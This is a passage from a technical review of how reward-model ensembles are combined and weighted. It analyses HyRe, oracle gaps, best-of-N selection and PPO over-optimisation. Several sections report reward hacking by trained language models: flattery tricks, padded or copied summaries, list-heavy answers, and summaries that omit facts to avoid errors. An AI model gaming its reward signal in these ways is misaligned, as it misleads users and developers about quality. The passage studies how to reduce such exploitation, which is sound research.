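| Reward model | Equal weights | Best head | Best weights | Closed by 1 label | By 5 | By 10 |
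|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 88.6% | 90.0% | 15% | 35% | 49% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 87.1% | 91.8% | 93.1% | −10% | 23% | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 9% | 22% | 31% |

On GRM-Gemma2-2B, ten labels close 2.6 points of the 6.0-point gap between equal and oracle weights. The equal-weight score is lower than the original model's 88.4%, however. Measured from the original model, the labels gain 1.3 of a possible 4.7 points, or 28%. Even with oracle weights, this model scores below the unmodified Skywork model's 94.0%, so a builder who can run an eight-billion-parameter model would gain more by switching models than by labelling pairs.

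In the direct comparison of rules, HyRe with five labels closes 38% of the gap between equal weights and GEM's oracle. It closes 46% with ten labels, 60% with 20 and 71% with 40. GEM closes 17% with 40 labels because estimation error cancels most of its gain, as in the forecast combination puzzle. HyRe gains 0.5 to 0.9 points with each doubling from 5 to 40 labels, with no sharp levelling off, and at 40 labels it is still 1.8 points below the oracle.

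### What the gap consists of

Let R be the real advantage, meaning the amount by which the best weights would beat equal weights on new pairs from the same task. Then

oracle gap = R + optimism,

gain from labels = R − shortfall.

Optimism is the extra accuracy from choosing weights to suit the particular test pairs. The shortfall is the accuracy the builder loses because a few labels can't pin down the best weights. The published scores give only their sum, which is 3.4 points for GRM-Gemma2-2B. More labels reduce the shortfall but not the optimism, so the percentages in the table probably understate how much of the real advantage HyRe captures. If 2 of the 6 points that oracle weights gain on that model were optimism, ten labels would have recovered 2.6 of 4.0 points, or 65%.

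### How large the optimism can be

Suppose 100 heads are each right on 85% of all possible pairs, err independently, and face a test of 100 pairs. A head's measured accuracy then has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 3.6 points.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the best head's accuracy would be overestimated by 9 points. The exact binomial calculation gives 8.2 points, which means the best head would appear to be right on about 93% of pairs and would drop back to 85% on the next test. If the heads' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate shrinks by a factor of √0.5, to about 6 points. Four times as many test pairs would halve the overestimate.

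If 100 heads were equally accurate, luck alone would separate the best and worst scores by about 18 points. The gap that Lee and colleagues measured averages 73 points, so much of the difference between their heads must be real, and the best head's lead owes less to luck. If the heads' accuracies followed a bell curve with that range, luck would add only about 2 points to the best head's score on 100 pairs. But a few very bad heads may account for most of the range while many good heads have similar accuracies, and then luck decides which good head scores highest. When a single head is chosen on 100 pairs, its score probably overstates its accuracy by 2 to 8 points.

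Chosen weights can fit the labels by luck more easily than a single chosen head can. Suppose the heads' margins are pure noise, independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. A theorem that J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 implies that with 100 heads and 100 pairs, there is a 50% chance that some non-negative weights rank every pair correctly. With three members and five pairs, the chance is 23%, so getting five out of five in the running example is weak evidence that the weights are good. On the real heads the extra freedom matters less, since the best weights beat the best head by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The heads share a network and agree on most pairs, which limits what a new weighting can change.

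The gap also closes unevenly across the four sections of RewardBench. The table gives the share that ten labels close.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 49% | −4% | 72% | 76% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 0% | 16% | 54% | 73% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 36% | 14% | 55% |

Chat Hard has the widest oracle gap on all three models, between 5.8 and 10.3 points, and labels recover little of it on the two smaller models. Optimism in the oracle scores would produce this pattern. The 456 Chat Hard pairs fall into six subsets of about 76, while the 1,431 Reasoning pairs fall into seven of about 204, so chance errors in measured accuracy are about 1.6 times as large on Chat Hard. The heads also differ less on Chat Hard than on mathematics and code, so ten labels are worse at identifying the good heads on Chat Hard. The published figures aren't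 enough to separate the two causes.

### Testing whether an oracle gap is luck

In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of a vision-language model on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed, and had each copy answer 240 test problems 16 times. A copy "covers" a problem if it answers correctly at least two of the 16 times. An oracle that picked the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more of the test than the best single copy did.

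The test shuffles the 80 recorded outcomes for each problem and splits them into five new groups of 16, so any differences between the groups are due to chance. Picking the best group for each problem still produced an average gap of 9.6 points over 2,000 shuffles, about 85% of the observed gap. In 7.4% of the shuffles, the gap was at least as large as the observed one. When Cakiroglu and colleagues chose the copy for each problem using eight of its responses and scored it on the other eight, the gap fell to 2.0 points. Going from two copies to five raised the apparent gap by 5.8 points, but the same change raised it by 5.1 points with shuffled outcomes, so most of the benefit of a bigger pool was also due to chance.

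That oracle makes a new choice for every problem, which leaves far more room for luck than one set of weights per subset, so the 85% shouldn't be applied to HyRe. A negative result also doesn't prove that there is no real gap. In simulations with a true gap of about 5 points, the test detected the gap in half of the cases with 16 responses per copy and in 90% with 64.

When Cakiroglu and colleagues trained copies harder and on two different datasets, the test did find specialists, with an oracle gap of 5.4 points compared with 3.2 after re-dealing. But even with a real oracle gap, a builder may not have a rule that can exploit it. Sending each problem to the copy trained on that kind of problem lost 0.9 points. It gained 1.9 points only under a much stricter standard, which required a copy to be right on about 70% of its attempts.

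Reward models usually give the same score every time, so there are no repeated responses to shuffle. Instead, a builder can randomly reassign which members ranked each labelled pair correctly, keeping the number of correct members per pair fixed, and see how many pairs the best member gets right. In the running example, two members are right on each of pairs 1 to 4 and one is right on pair 5, so there are 243 possible assignments. In 207 of them, or 85%, some member gets at least four pairs right. A's record of four out of five is therefore what one would expect from three equally good members.

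### Learning curves with more labels

Komiyama and colleagues measured how quickly fitted weights improve on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. The best single model solved 90.0% and the optimal weights 93.3%, a difference of one problem. Averaged over 100 runs, weights fitted on five problems came close to the best single model. This result somewhat overstates their accuracy because the 30 test problems include the five used for fitting.

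Their other test avoids this by fitting weights on the thirty labelled problems of the 2024 contest and applying them to the 2025 contest, for every combination of three models out of eleven. The ensemble matched or beat its strongest member in 106 of the 165 combinations and did worse in the rest.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, report a longer curve. They had LLM judges compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, then treated each attribute as a member and fitted weights to match preference labels. They fitted separate weights for each of 17 sources of preference pairs and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. The table shows the gain over the judge's own overall verdict, averaged over the four judges that were tested at every budget.

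| Labels per source | Labels in total | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 544 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 1,088 | 1.1 |
| 128 | 2,176 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 4,352 | 3.2 |
| All | 35,156 | 4.8 |

The last row is a ceiling that is not optimistic, since it uses many training labels and no test answers. The fit reaches 9% of that ceiling with 32 labels per source, where two of the four judges get worse, and 68% with 256. HyRe needs far fewer labels to close a similar share of its gap, probably because Cao and colleagues fit all 87 weights jointly. Their weights still beat fine-tuning on all four judges at 256 labels, but fine-tuning was better on three with all the labels.

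The gains vary a lot between sources. On RewardBench, one set of weights fitted on 3,361 pairs lowered the average accuracy of 21 judges from 87.5% to 87.3%. HyRe's gains on that benchmark come from fitting separate weights for each subset, and a single set for all subsets may help little. The largest gain, 29 points, was on RM-Bench, where Cao and colleagues used only pairs in which the preferred response is plain and the rejected one elaborate. The weights could score well by learning to prefer plain responses. Testing on held-out pairs from the same collection wouldn't expose this problem, because those pairs follow the same pattern.

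### Counting the labels

HyRe's label counts are per subset, so ten labels per subset comes to 210 for RewardBench if one counts 21 subsets, or 270 if one counts the 27 datasets that Lee and colleagues mention. Forty labels for each of 21 subsets would be 28% of the 2,985 pairs in the four main sections. Someone with a single task, such as rating replies to customer complaints, needs only ten or forty labels. Someone building a general assistant needs that many for each task, or for each task and user if the weights are personal.

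On the benchmark, the subset's name shows which weights to use, but users' prompts don't come with a subset name. Using the wrong weights for a prompt can lower scores a lot. When Lee and colleagues mixed labels from mathematics and harmless requests, weights from the harmless requests alone lowered the mathematics score by 27 points, while an even mixture lowered the score on either task by only about a point. This evidence comes from a single pair of subsets, but if other tasks combine as easily, a builder could start with a few broad groups and split one only when the labels show a clear gain.

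### Checking fitted weights before using them

A builder can measure the real gain without an oracle by never scoring a pair with weights that the same pair helped to set.

1. For each task, label pairs drawn at random from the prompts that the ensemble will face.
2. Set aside a fifth of the labels and fit the weights on the rest. Make every other choice that uses labels, such as a temperature, on the fitting part too.
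3. On the pairs set aside, count how many the fitted weights rank correctly and how many uniform averaging does, after rescaling the margins if the members' scales differ.
4. Repeat with a different fifth until every label has served once as a test pair, then start again with new random splits and average the results.
5. Add up the counts over all tasks. If the fitted weights have a clear lead, refit them on all the labels and use them. Otherwise, average.

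For HyRe, the builder can hold out one pair at a time with almost no extra computation, because removing a pair only means subtracting the heads' mistakes on that pair from their counts. Each pair then gets a score from weights based on all the other labels.

A single task rarely has enough labels to show which rule is more accurate. If the two rules disagree on 10% of pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about √(0.10/n) for n test pairs. That is 5 points with 40 pairs, about twice the gain that ten labels gave on GRM-Gemma2-2B. With 840 pairs from 21 tasks it is 1.1 points, which is small enough to detect such a gain. Repeating the splits averages out the luck of a particular split but doesn't add labels. The intervals of about ±0.14 points that Lee and colleagues give for 100 heads come from 200 repeated splits of the same pairs, so they understate how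 much the results could change on new pairs.

Comparing only two or three rules this way also helps, because picking the best of a hundred variants on the held-out pairs would bring back the optimistic bias that the procedure is meant to remove.

In the running example, the builder can set aside one pair at a time and fit the weights to the other four by making their smallest margin as large as possible. With pair 5 set aside, the weights are 0.83 on A and 0.17 on B, and the ensemble gets pair 5 wrong by a margin of 0.10. It ranks each of the other pairs correctly when that pair is set aside, though it gets pair 2 right by only 0.04. The fitted weights therefore rank four of the five pairs correctly, while the oracle weights rank all five correctly. Averaging the rescaled margins also gets four, so these labels give the builder no reason to prefer the fitted weights.

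## Whether the ranking holds when the ensemble selects or trains

RewardBench tests ensembles on existing responses. Developers mostly use reward models to select high-scoring responses or train models to produce them, and those responses differ from the ones on a benchmark. A combining rule that ranks benchmark pairs more accurately may therefore not give better results in selection or training.

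### Picking the best of N, and training on the reward

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the ensemble scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This shifts the distribution of responses away from the model's usual one without changing the model. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.2 for 64 and 8.4 for 12,500.

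Reinforcement learning does change the language model, by making high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually maximise

average reward − β · (KL divergence from the original model).

A small β lets the model drift further to increase its reward. The experiments below use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for this kind of training.

Selection and training both favor responses with high scores, and a score is the response's quality plus the ensemble's error. The ensemble therefore probably overrates the response with the highest score. Suppose the candidates' quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the ensemble's error is independent of quality and has variance v. The highest-scoring of 32 candidates then has an average quality of 2.07/√(1 + v), and its score overstates that quality by an average of 2.07·v/√(1 + v). The table calculates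 v with the formula for correlated members from the discussion of averaging, using an error variance of 1 for each member.

| Ensemble | v | Quality of the pick | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0 | 2.07 | 0 |
| Five members, independent errors | 0.20 | 1.89 | 0.38 |
| A hundred members, error correlation 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Five members, error correlation 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.64 | 0.98 |
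| One member | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Using five correlated members instead of one cuts the overstatement by a third but improves the selected response by only 12%. An ensemble can therefore look much more trustworthy without selecting much better responses.

In this model, more candidates always mean a better pick on average. But quality can fall if a few rare responses have errors far larger than the rest. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick, such as empty flattery, that makes every member add ten points. The chance that at least one of 16 candidates contains the trick is 1.6%. With 12,500 candidates it is practically certain, and a response with the trick gets picked. If the trick works on only one member of five, it raises the average score by two points instead of ten.

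This fault would barely affect a benchmark score, because almost none of the benchmark's pairs contain the trick. As a developer searches more, average accuracy matters less and the mistakes that all the members share matter more. Researchers call the resulting decline in quality "over-optimisation" and the behaviour that earns undeserved reward "reward hacking".

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much picking the highest-scoring output exploits the errors of a single reward model. One of their largest reward models picked the best of several summaries, and other models then scored its picks. With 64 candidates, the picking model scored its choices 2.21 points above the average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models with separate pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the picking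 model or its pretraining. The gap between the picking model and the separately pretrained ones grew from 0.15 points with two candidates to 0.53 with 64. This comparison misses errors that all the models share, so the true overstatement is probably larger.

### Rules that penalise disagreement

Two rules try to protect the ensemble by distrusting responses on which its members disagree. The minimum takes the lowest score that any member gives:

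R = min(r₁, …, r_K).

The variance-penalised mean subtracts a multiple of the members' variance:

R = mean(r₁, …, r_K) − λ · variance(r₁, …, r_K),

where the builder chooses λ. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead. Here are three responses scored by three members, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
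| Trick that fools one member | 5, 1, 1 | 2.33 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Trick that fools all three | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5 | 5.00 |

Both rules rank the sound answer above the trick that fools one reward model, whereas the mean ranks the trick higher. No rule in the table ranks the sound answer above the trick that fools all three.

Despite this protection, the minimum is noisier than the mean on ordinary responses. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors with variance s², the mean has an error variance of 0.20s² and the minimum one of 0.45s². The minimum also needs members whose offsets match, as explained earlier. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a λ that worked for one ensemble may be far too large for another.

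### Two experiments from 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of these rules on language models. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgment, both to label the preference pairs for training much smaller reward models and to evaluate the results. In half of the experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. Each ensemble had five members that shared pretraining and data and differed only in their random seeds.

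In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of members with 44 million parameters scored about 30% higher than single members when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, selecting by the plain mean led to over-optimisation, where quality began to fall as N grew, but selecting by the minimum or the variance-penalised mean did not.

Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules only reduced it. With a small penalty (β = 0.01), they stopped it without visibly lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality a lot.

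Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative rules practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-N. But their design excludes one of the main sources of shared error, the systematic biases in human labels. The large reward model defines quality and the wrong labels are random, so the labels contain no such bias for all five members to learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and got a less hopeful result. The table below shows how often the picks beat the original language model's responses with the largest reward models and separate pretraining. The best-of-N columns use 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

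| Rule | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The plain mean ranked first on both tasks. The conservative rules beat it only on summaries with the smaller reward models, and with the smallest their lead was a point or less. This is consistent with the minimum being noisier, and it doesn't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, who searched about 200 times as widely and used smaller reward models.

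The reinforcement-learning results show how much the origin of the ensemble's members matters. The table gives the score that a much larger reward model assigned to dialogue assistants trained with the smallest, 220-million-parameter reward models.

| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
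| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every row gets worse when β falls from 0.05 to 0.025, so every ensemble eventually over-optimises. At the lowest β, pretraining the members separately raises the score from averaging by 1.18 points. Penalising disagreement raises the score by 0.20 points when the members share their pretraining and lowers it by 0.58 when they don't.

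With the largest reward models, the ensembles still scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than the single model at the weakest KL penalty, β = 0.01, while the mean and the penalised mean differed by less than 0.1. Eisenstein and colleagues give no intervals for these scores, so the small differences between rules could be due to chance.

The larger reward model that judged these results had learned from the same human labels as the ensemble's members. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge instead, they saw more reward hacking. A judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can share its mistakes and so overlook them.

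### Why ensembles reduce reward hacking without ending it

As the variance formula showed, averaging reduces only the part of the members' errors that they don't share. Call the shared part c and each member's own part u, and suppose the parts are independent. The expected disagreement among the members, measured as the average squared distance from their mean, is then

var(u) · (K − 1)/K.

It depends only on u, which averaging already reduces, so a penalty on disagreement can't touch c.

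*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no statistic of the members' scores can reveal the error they share without further assumptions. If every member gives a response a 5, its quality may be 5 with no error, or 2 with a shared error of 3. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as human labels or a program that checks the answer.

The same paper limits how far search can inflate the score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the pick from N candidates overstates its quality, apart from a constant for each prompt, by at most

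√(2v · log N)

on average, where v is the variance of the bell curve that bounds the ensemble's error. The pick's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises the limit by only 41%, but the logarithm depends on the assumption about tails. A trick worth ten points breaks it. The limit also covers training only if the ensemble's errors remain as well behaved as the language model changes, and training can push the model towards exactly the responses where they don't.

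Eisenstein and colleagues found several undesirable behaviours that every ensemble member rewarded. Besides the assistant that answered half its questions with lists, they trained summarisers whose summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. In the human data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but training greatly amplified the difference. When they rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers, since a summary that states little contains few errors. Ensembles helped little on that task, and separate pretraining made little difference, presumably because every member rewarded the same strategy.

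Reward models trained on the same preferences may agree with one another far from their training data and extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Fitted weights can help only if some of the models don't reward a given trick and the labelled pairs include examples of it.

### The 2026 audit of aggregation rules

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026) compares combination rules directly on best-of-N selection. It uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, so quality is whether the selected answer is correct. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidates for each problem. Five small reward models scored them, three from the DeBERTa family and one each built on Gemma and Mistral, and the comparison covers all 31 non-empty subsets of the five. Each rule's weights and settings were fixed on 120 problems, and the rule was then tested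 on a separate 120.

With all five judges and 32 candidates, the rules compare as follows. CARE is a method meant to model the errors that judges share.

| Rule | Right answers out of 120 | Difference from the uniform mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 | −0.025 (−0.067 to 0.008) |
| CARE | 11 | −0.008 (−0.050 to 0.033) |
| Uniform mean | 12 | |
| Covariance weights | 13 | +0.008 (−0.017 to 0.042) |
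| Minimum | 13 | +0.008 (−0.017 to 0.042) |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 | +0.008 (−0.017 to 0.042) |

No rule differs reliably from the uniform mean. The three rules with a nominal lead are each ahead by one problem.

A test this small was unlikely to show a difference. The published figures imply that only 44 of the 120 problems had a right answer among their 32 candidates, so every rule had to fail on the other 76. The width of the interval suggests that a weighted rule and the uniform mean differed on only about three problems, with one rule right on two of them and the other right on one. For an exact sign test to find a difference at the usual 5% level, a rule would have had to gain six problems over the mean and lose none, getting 18 right to the mean's 12. If the rules kept differing on 2.5% of problems, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.8 percentage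 points would require about 2,800 problems.

The result means that the rules could perform equally well, or that the weighted rules could gain up to four points over the uniform mean, which would be large next to the mean's 10%. It does rule out a large advantage for the uniform mean on this task. The judges and the generator were small, and only 3% of the candidates were correct, so the audit is weak evidence about strong judges choosing among mostly good answers.

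The audit has more power to compare ensembles with single judges, because it averages over every subset of a given size. The mean of all five judges picked a right answer 2.8 points more often than the average single judge (interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also cut the overstatement of the selected answer by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Every rule except covariance weighting overstated more than the uniform mean, so the minimum and the penalised mean gave no extra protection against inflated scores here.

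An earlier run measured quality with a different yardstick, a separate reward model. Using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement by 33% with one generator and 46% with another. It reduced the shortfall in quality, compared with the best candidate, by only 10% and 16%. The bell-curve model predicts this pattern, but reward models can be poor yardsticks. When the audit compared two from different families, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Results that rest on a stand-in for human judgement, including most of those from 2023, are uncertain for the same reason.

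### HyRe's choice of summaries

Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on best-of-N selection using a public set of summaries that people had already rated, so their result doesn't depend on a second reward model. A random choice wins 50% of comparisons.

| Weights | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 61.4% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 60.0% |
| HyRe, 2 labels | 61.7% |
| HyRe, 4 labels | 62.4% |
| HyRe, 8 labels | 63.1% |
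| HyRe, 16 labels | 63.5% |

HyRe is 1.4 points worse than uniform weights with one label, level with two and 2.1 points better with 16, although Lee and colleagues describe it as consistently better. The gain with 16 labels is smaller than the roughly three points that a similar number added in their comparison of rules on RewardBench, but the ordering is the same. They made more than 4,000 comparisons, over 30 times as many as the audit's 120 problems, so they could detect differences about one-sixth as large.

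The two studies are therefore compatible. Weights fitted on labels from the target task probably improve selection a little, and the audit was too small to detect an improvement of that size. Lee and colleagues' test used a fixed set of rated summaries, so it doesn't show whether the gain would hold in a search through thousands of candidates. Fitted weights also rely on fewer heads, so an error in any one of them affects the combined score more.

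### Benchmark accuracy as a guide to results

Malik and colleagues checked how well accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts results in use. For best-of-N, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick one answer per prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the answers they picked.

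A small gain in accuracy may not be visible in selection, even with a correlation this high across 113 models of very different quality. Nine of the models, with benchmark scores between 50 and 69, also went through the training experiment described next. Among these, an extra point on the benchmark goes with only about 0.2 points more in best-of-16. If a better aggregation rule worked the same way, a four-point gain on the benchmark would add less than one point in selection.

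Benchmark accuracy also depends partly on comparisons that selection doesn't involve. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2026 study by Eddie Landesberg of 5,000 prompts with four responses each. He found that a judge's overall correlation with human labels greatly overstated its value for choosing among responses to one prompt, because the correlation came mostly from differences between prompts. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

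Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with each of 17 reward models, starting each time from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, built on Tulu models and trained on matching prompts | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones, built and trained the same way | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
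| Two built on Tulu but trained on other prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine good reward models, benchmark accuracy made no difference to training results. The best result, 60.7, came from training on a model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark, while training on the highest-scoring of the nine gave 59.8. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores of all and were the best at picking from 16 answers, but training on them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the model it trains, and advise developers to copy a top-scoring reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself.

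The levelling-off may be partly due to how it was measured. The reported results include only the best checkpoint from each run, so they don't show any decline after the peak. Two reward models could reach the same peak even if one led to much worse over-optimisation later, which is the problem ensembles are meant to reduce.

Their finding complicates the choice of ensemble members. Averaging works better when members make varied mistakes, as those from different families tend to, but most of these members will come from a different lineage than the policy. Malik and colleagues trained only on single reward models, so their runs don't show whether averaging across families would cancel the mismatch or add to it. RaRE's gain in training came from two judges and depended on discarding the responses they disagreed about, so it is too small a test to settle the question.
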